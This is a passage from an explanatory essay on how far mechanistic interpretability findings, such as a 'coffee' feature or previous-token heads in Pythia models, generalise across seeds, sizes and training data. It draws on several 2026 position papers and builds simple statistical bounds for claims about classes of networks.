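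The calculation assumes independent draws. Ten chat models made from one base model are close to a single draw, as the comparison of fine-tuned copies showed. Shared training data cause a similar problem for any class in which the data vary. Suppose networks always learn a coffee feature from half of all text collections and never learn one from the other half. If the team trains nine networks on one collection, each from a different seed, the chance that all nine have the feature is 50%. If each network were instead trained on an independently drawn collection, the chance would be 0.2%. The nine networks trained on one collection therefore count as only one case for the class of collections, although they count as nine for the class of seeds on that collection.

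The bound also depends on when the team chose the feature. If it discovered the coffee feature in A and then looked for it in four other networks, A doesn't count, because the team would never have tested a feature that A lacked. The bound is then 0.47 instead of 0.55. Screening many features and reporting only the successes is a bigger problem. If the team tests 100 features that each occur in half the networks, about three will turn up in all five by chance.

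Finally, the calculation assumes that every test gives the right answer. If the matching procedure reports a coffee feature in 10% of the networks that don't have one, the bound for five networks drops from 0.55 to 0.50.

### When a head forms and where

Anyone making a claim about a class also has to say in what respect its members are alike. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds two attention heads that track noun phrases in the language model Pythia-14M and reports them as heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. The head numbers can't be expected to carry over to a retrained network, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The heads' layer, their function, or the stage of training at which they form might carry over.

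Trott tested two of his five axes of correspondence, timing and position, on a much simpler kind of head, which attends from each token to the one before it. He used nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and gave all 36 networks sentences from ten English stories. For a sentence of $m$ tokens, the score of head $h$ is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{i=2}^{m} A_h(i,\, i-1)$$

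where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of its attention that the head gives to the previous token when it processes token $i$. In a sentence of four tokens, a head that gives the previous token 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 of its attention scores 0.8. Trott recorded the highest-scoring head in each network at 16 points in training, most of them within the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps.

Heads of this kind appeared at nearly the same time in all the networks, around step 1,000, after training on roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 networks, with the training step as its only input, explained 95% of the variance in the highest scores. The remaining differences correlated with network size. In larger networks, the heads tended to form earlier and faster and to reach higher scores.

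Their position varied much more. In the smallest model, which has six layers, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across sizes, Trott found only a weak tendency towards the middle layers. The evidence on position is also less robust because, unlike the results on timing, it changed when he used other measures, such as a head's attention to the previous token divided by its attention to the current one.

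The claim that Pythia networks form a previous-token head after about 2 billion tokens is well supported, but they don't all form it in layer 3, even when they differ only in their seed. We don't know whether the heads have the same function, because Trott recorded where they attend without removing any of them.

The sample is also effectively smaller than 36 networks. Thirty-six independent successes would give a lower bound of 0.92 on the success rate, but the networks come in four sizes that differ systematically, so the bound for each size rests on nine networks and is at best 0.72. All 36 learned from the same text, so they count as only one case for any claim about networks trained on different texts.

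Trott deliberately chose a narrow class of simple heads, because if findings didn't generalise in an easy case, there would be little hope elsewhere. That is a reasonable method, but success in an easy case is weak evidence about harder ones. He expected these heads to recur because attending to the previous token helps to predict the next, and because their description uses only tokens, the units the network processes. A feature for an abstract human concept has neither advantage. The comparison of Pythia with Mamba fits this pattern, since latents for fixed phrases had closer counterparts than latents for abstract ideas.

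### Two sets of requirements

Two position papers from 2026 set out what researchers should establish before extending a claim. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues ask researchers to specify three things. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question, such as the average fall in the probability of "espresso" when the team ablates A's coffee latent. The intervention class is the set of changes the experimenter makes, here ablations of that latent. The equivalence class contains all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. If the word "coffin" never appears in the test texts, this class includes both "responds to coffee" and "responds to the letters 'coff'".

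Some uses require a smaller equivalence class than others. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may require only the right subspace, while editing a piece of knowledge requires the individual directions within it.

Joshi and colleagues also grade claims by the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An associational claim is that the latent's activity correlates with texts about coffee. An interventional claim is that ablating the latent changes A's output on average over some set of prompts. A counterfactual claim is that, on one particular prompt, A would have written "tea" if the latent had been inactive. Evidence for a claim on one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher rung. The boundary between interventions and counterfactuals is less clear for networks than for patients, because an experimenter can run the same prompt again with only the latent removed. Joshi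 and colleagues hold that a counterfactual also needs a model of what stays fixed, but they list when interventions and counterfactuals coincide in Transformers as an open question.

Extending an effect to new conditions requires a further argument that the effect is transportable, meaning that it survives the differences between the old setting and the new one. Suppose ablating the coffee latent lowers the share of answers that mention coffee by 40 percentage points on prompts about breakfast and by 10 points on all others. Half the team's test prompts are about breakfast, so the average effect is 25 points. If only a tenth of users' prompts are about breakfast, the team can predict an effect of 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10 = 13 points, provided that the mix of prompts is the only difference. This calculation doesn't predict the effect in model B, which may respond differently to each type of prompt.

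Joshi and colleagues support their case with a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, annotated mostly by language models. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher rung than the method reached, or in 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count. The figure is rough, since seven language models that repeated the exercise gave rates from 34% to 66%. The study counts "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but the accompanying checklist lists "X encodes Y" as an association, so the vocabulary is unsettled even within the paper. The study measures how causal a claim sounds, not how many networks it covers. The checklist does address coverage, and ends with a line for authors to complete: "This applies to: (and not beyond)".

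Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, propose a cycle of questions instead. Researchers should treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis. They should then find out whether the network uses the information the unit carries, what the unit does, how it depends on other units, and what stays the same across seeds, stages of training, tasks and network sizes. At every step, they should ask how much the answer depends on how they measured it. One study may cover only some of these questions.

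When experimenters briefly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the birds recover. The temporary silencing also disturbed other circuits, so it didn't isolate what the region does. In neural networks, ablating an attention head can have the opposite effect and understate what the head does, because later components partly compensate for its loss. An ablation on its own is therefore weak evidence that features in two networks do the same job.

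The proposals differ most in what to do when a finding fails to extend. If the coffee team stated in advance that its claim was about a single direction, and B has no such direction, then under Joshi's checklist the claim applies to A but not to B. Hu and colleagues also see the failure as a reason to reconsider the unit. They cite work in which a circuit's algorithm persisted while its components changed, and Gerasimov's finding that subspaces recur when single latents don't. Perhaps A and B share a subspace for hot drinks, and the single direction was specific to A.

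Revising the unit can lead to real discoveries, as it did in modular addition, where circles recur even though their particular frequencies don't. But a researcher who keeps moving to broader descriptions will eventually find one that fits every network. "Both models process words about drinks" is true of A and B but gives an engineer almost no information. As a safeguard, the sampling calculation suggests treating a kind that the team redefined after looking at five networks as a new hypothesis. Those five networks no longer count as evidence for it, so the team should fix the estimand and then test new networks.

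### The cost of a wider claim

Meeting these requirements takes a lot of labor and computation. Joshi and colleagues note that interventions require many experiments and people to annotate the outputs. Testing whether a finding holds across seeds also requires training every network in the sample, which is feasible for nine models with 410 million parameters but hardly for nine of the largest commercial ones. Most developers release neither models trained with other seeds nor checkpoints from training.

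Some researchers also doubt that the effort is necessary. In a 2025 post, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed judging interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. If a coffee monitor works on a demanding test, its makers may not care what kind of feature it relies on. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test predicts success elsewhere only if the test rules out explanations that would hold on the test but fail later. They cite sparse autoencoder probes that stopped working when the inputs changed.

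Trott argues that the lack of seeds makes the question harder to investigate but no less important. Researchers can use open families such as Pythia and OLMo 2, and a study of position doesn't need checkpoints. These options help with small networks, but much larger models remain untested. Trott's four sizes span a factor of about 30, and a model with 410 billion parameters is 1,000 times larger than the biggest of them. A trend across the four sizes is a reason to expect a particular result in the large model, but the small networks aren't a sample of the class it belongs to.

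Only a claim that extends beyond one model requires the expense of studying others. A team that can afford to study only one large model can still make a well-supported claim about that model. Joshi and colleagues say that their checklist isn't meant to discourage exploratory work, and that a narrow claim with clear limits contributes more than a broad one that goes beyond its evidence.

### One finding, three claims

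Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a mechanistic explanation to be falsifiable and define its faithfulness for one model over one distribution of inputs. The same approach suits claims about features. The coffee team could state its finding in three ways, each broader than the last.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
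|---|---|---|
| Latent 812 of our first dictionary for layer 12 of A is active on mentions of coffee in English web text, and ablating it there makes coffee words less likely. | Coffee texts and near misses collected without looking at the latent; ablations of other latents that are active about as often | The latent misses "espresso" or responds to "coffin", or ablating it has no more effect than ablating the others |
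| Layer 12 of A has a direction that responds to coffee in such text and that A uses when it writes about coffee. | The same tests on matching latents from dictionaries with other seeds, of another type and trained on other text; similar effects when the team ablates each of them | Neither the latent nor a small subspace returns, or the matching latents have different effects |
| At least 55% of networks with A's design and data have a coffee feature with this effect. | Success in five new networks from random seeds, with A left out and the criterion of sameness fixed beforehand | Far fewer of the next networks have it |

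The claims don't imply one another. Latent 812 may not activate on "espresso" because a more specific latent has absorbed that case, which would refute the claim about the latent but not the one about the network. Network A could also have a real coffee feature that no other network shares.

The sampling calculation also applies to dictionaries. If the team finds the latent from its first dictionary in both of the other two, the lower bound on the return rate is 0.22. To establish a rate of 0.95, Gerasimov's standard for a stable latent, the team would need to find it in 59 further dictionaries without a miss.

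The wording of a claim about the class determines how easily someone could refute it. If the team wrote that every network with A's design and data has the feature, one network without it would refute the claim. The claim that at least 55% have it allows for a few such networks, but finding the feature in no more than two of the next ten would be strong evidence against it, since that would happen less than 3% of the time if the share were 55% or higher. "Language models learn a coffee feature" doesn't specify a class or a share, so its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as an exception.

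A network counts as a counterexample only if the team has searched it properly. A single dictionary often lacks latents that appear when it is trained with another seed. Before reporting that a network has no coffee feature, the team should therefore retrain the dictionary several times with different seeds and also try a probe on labelled texts.
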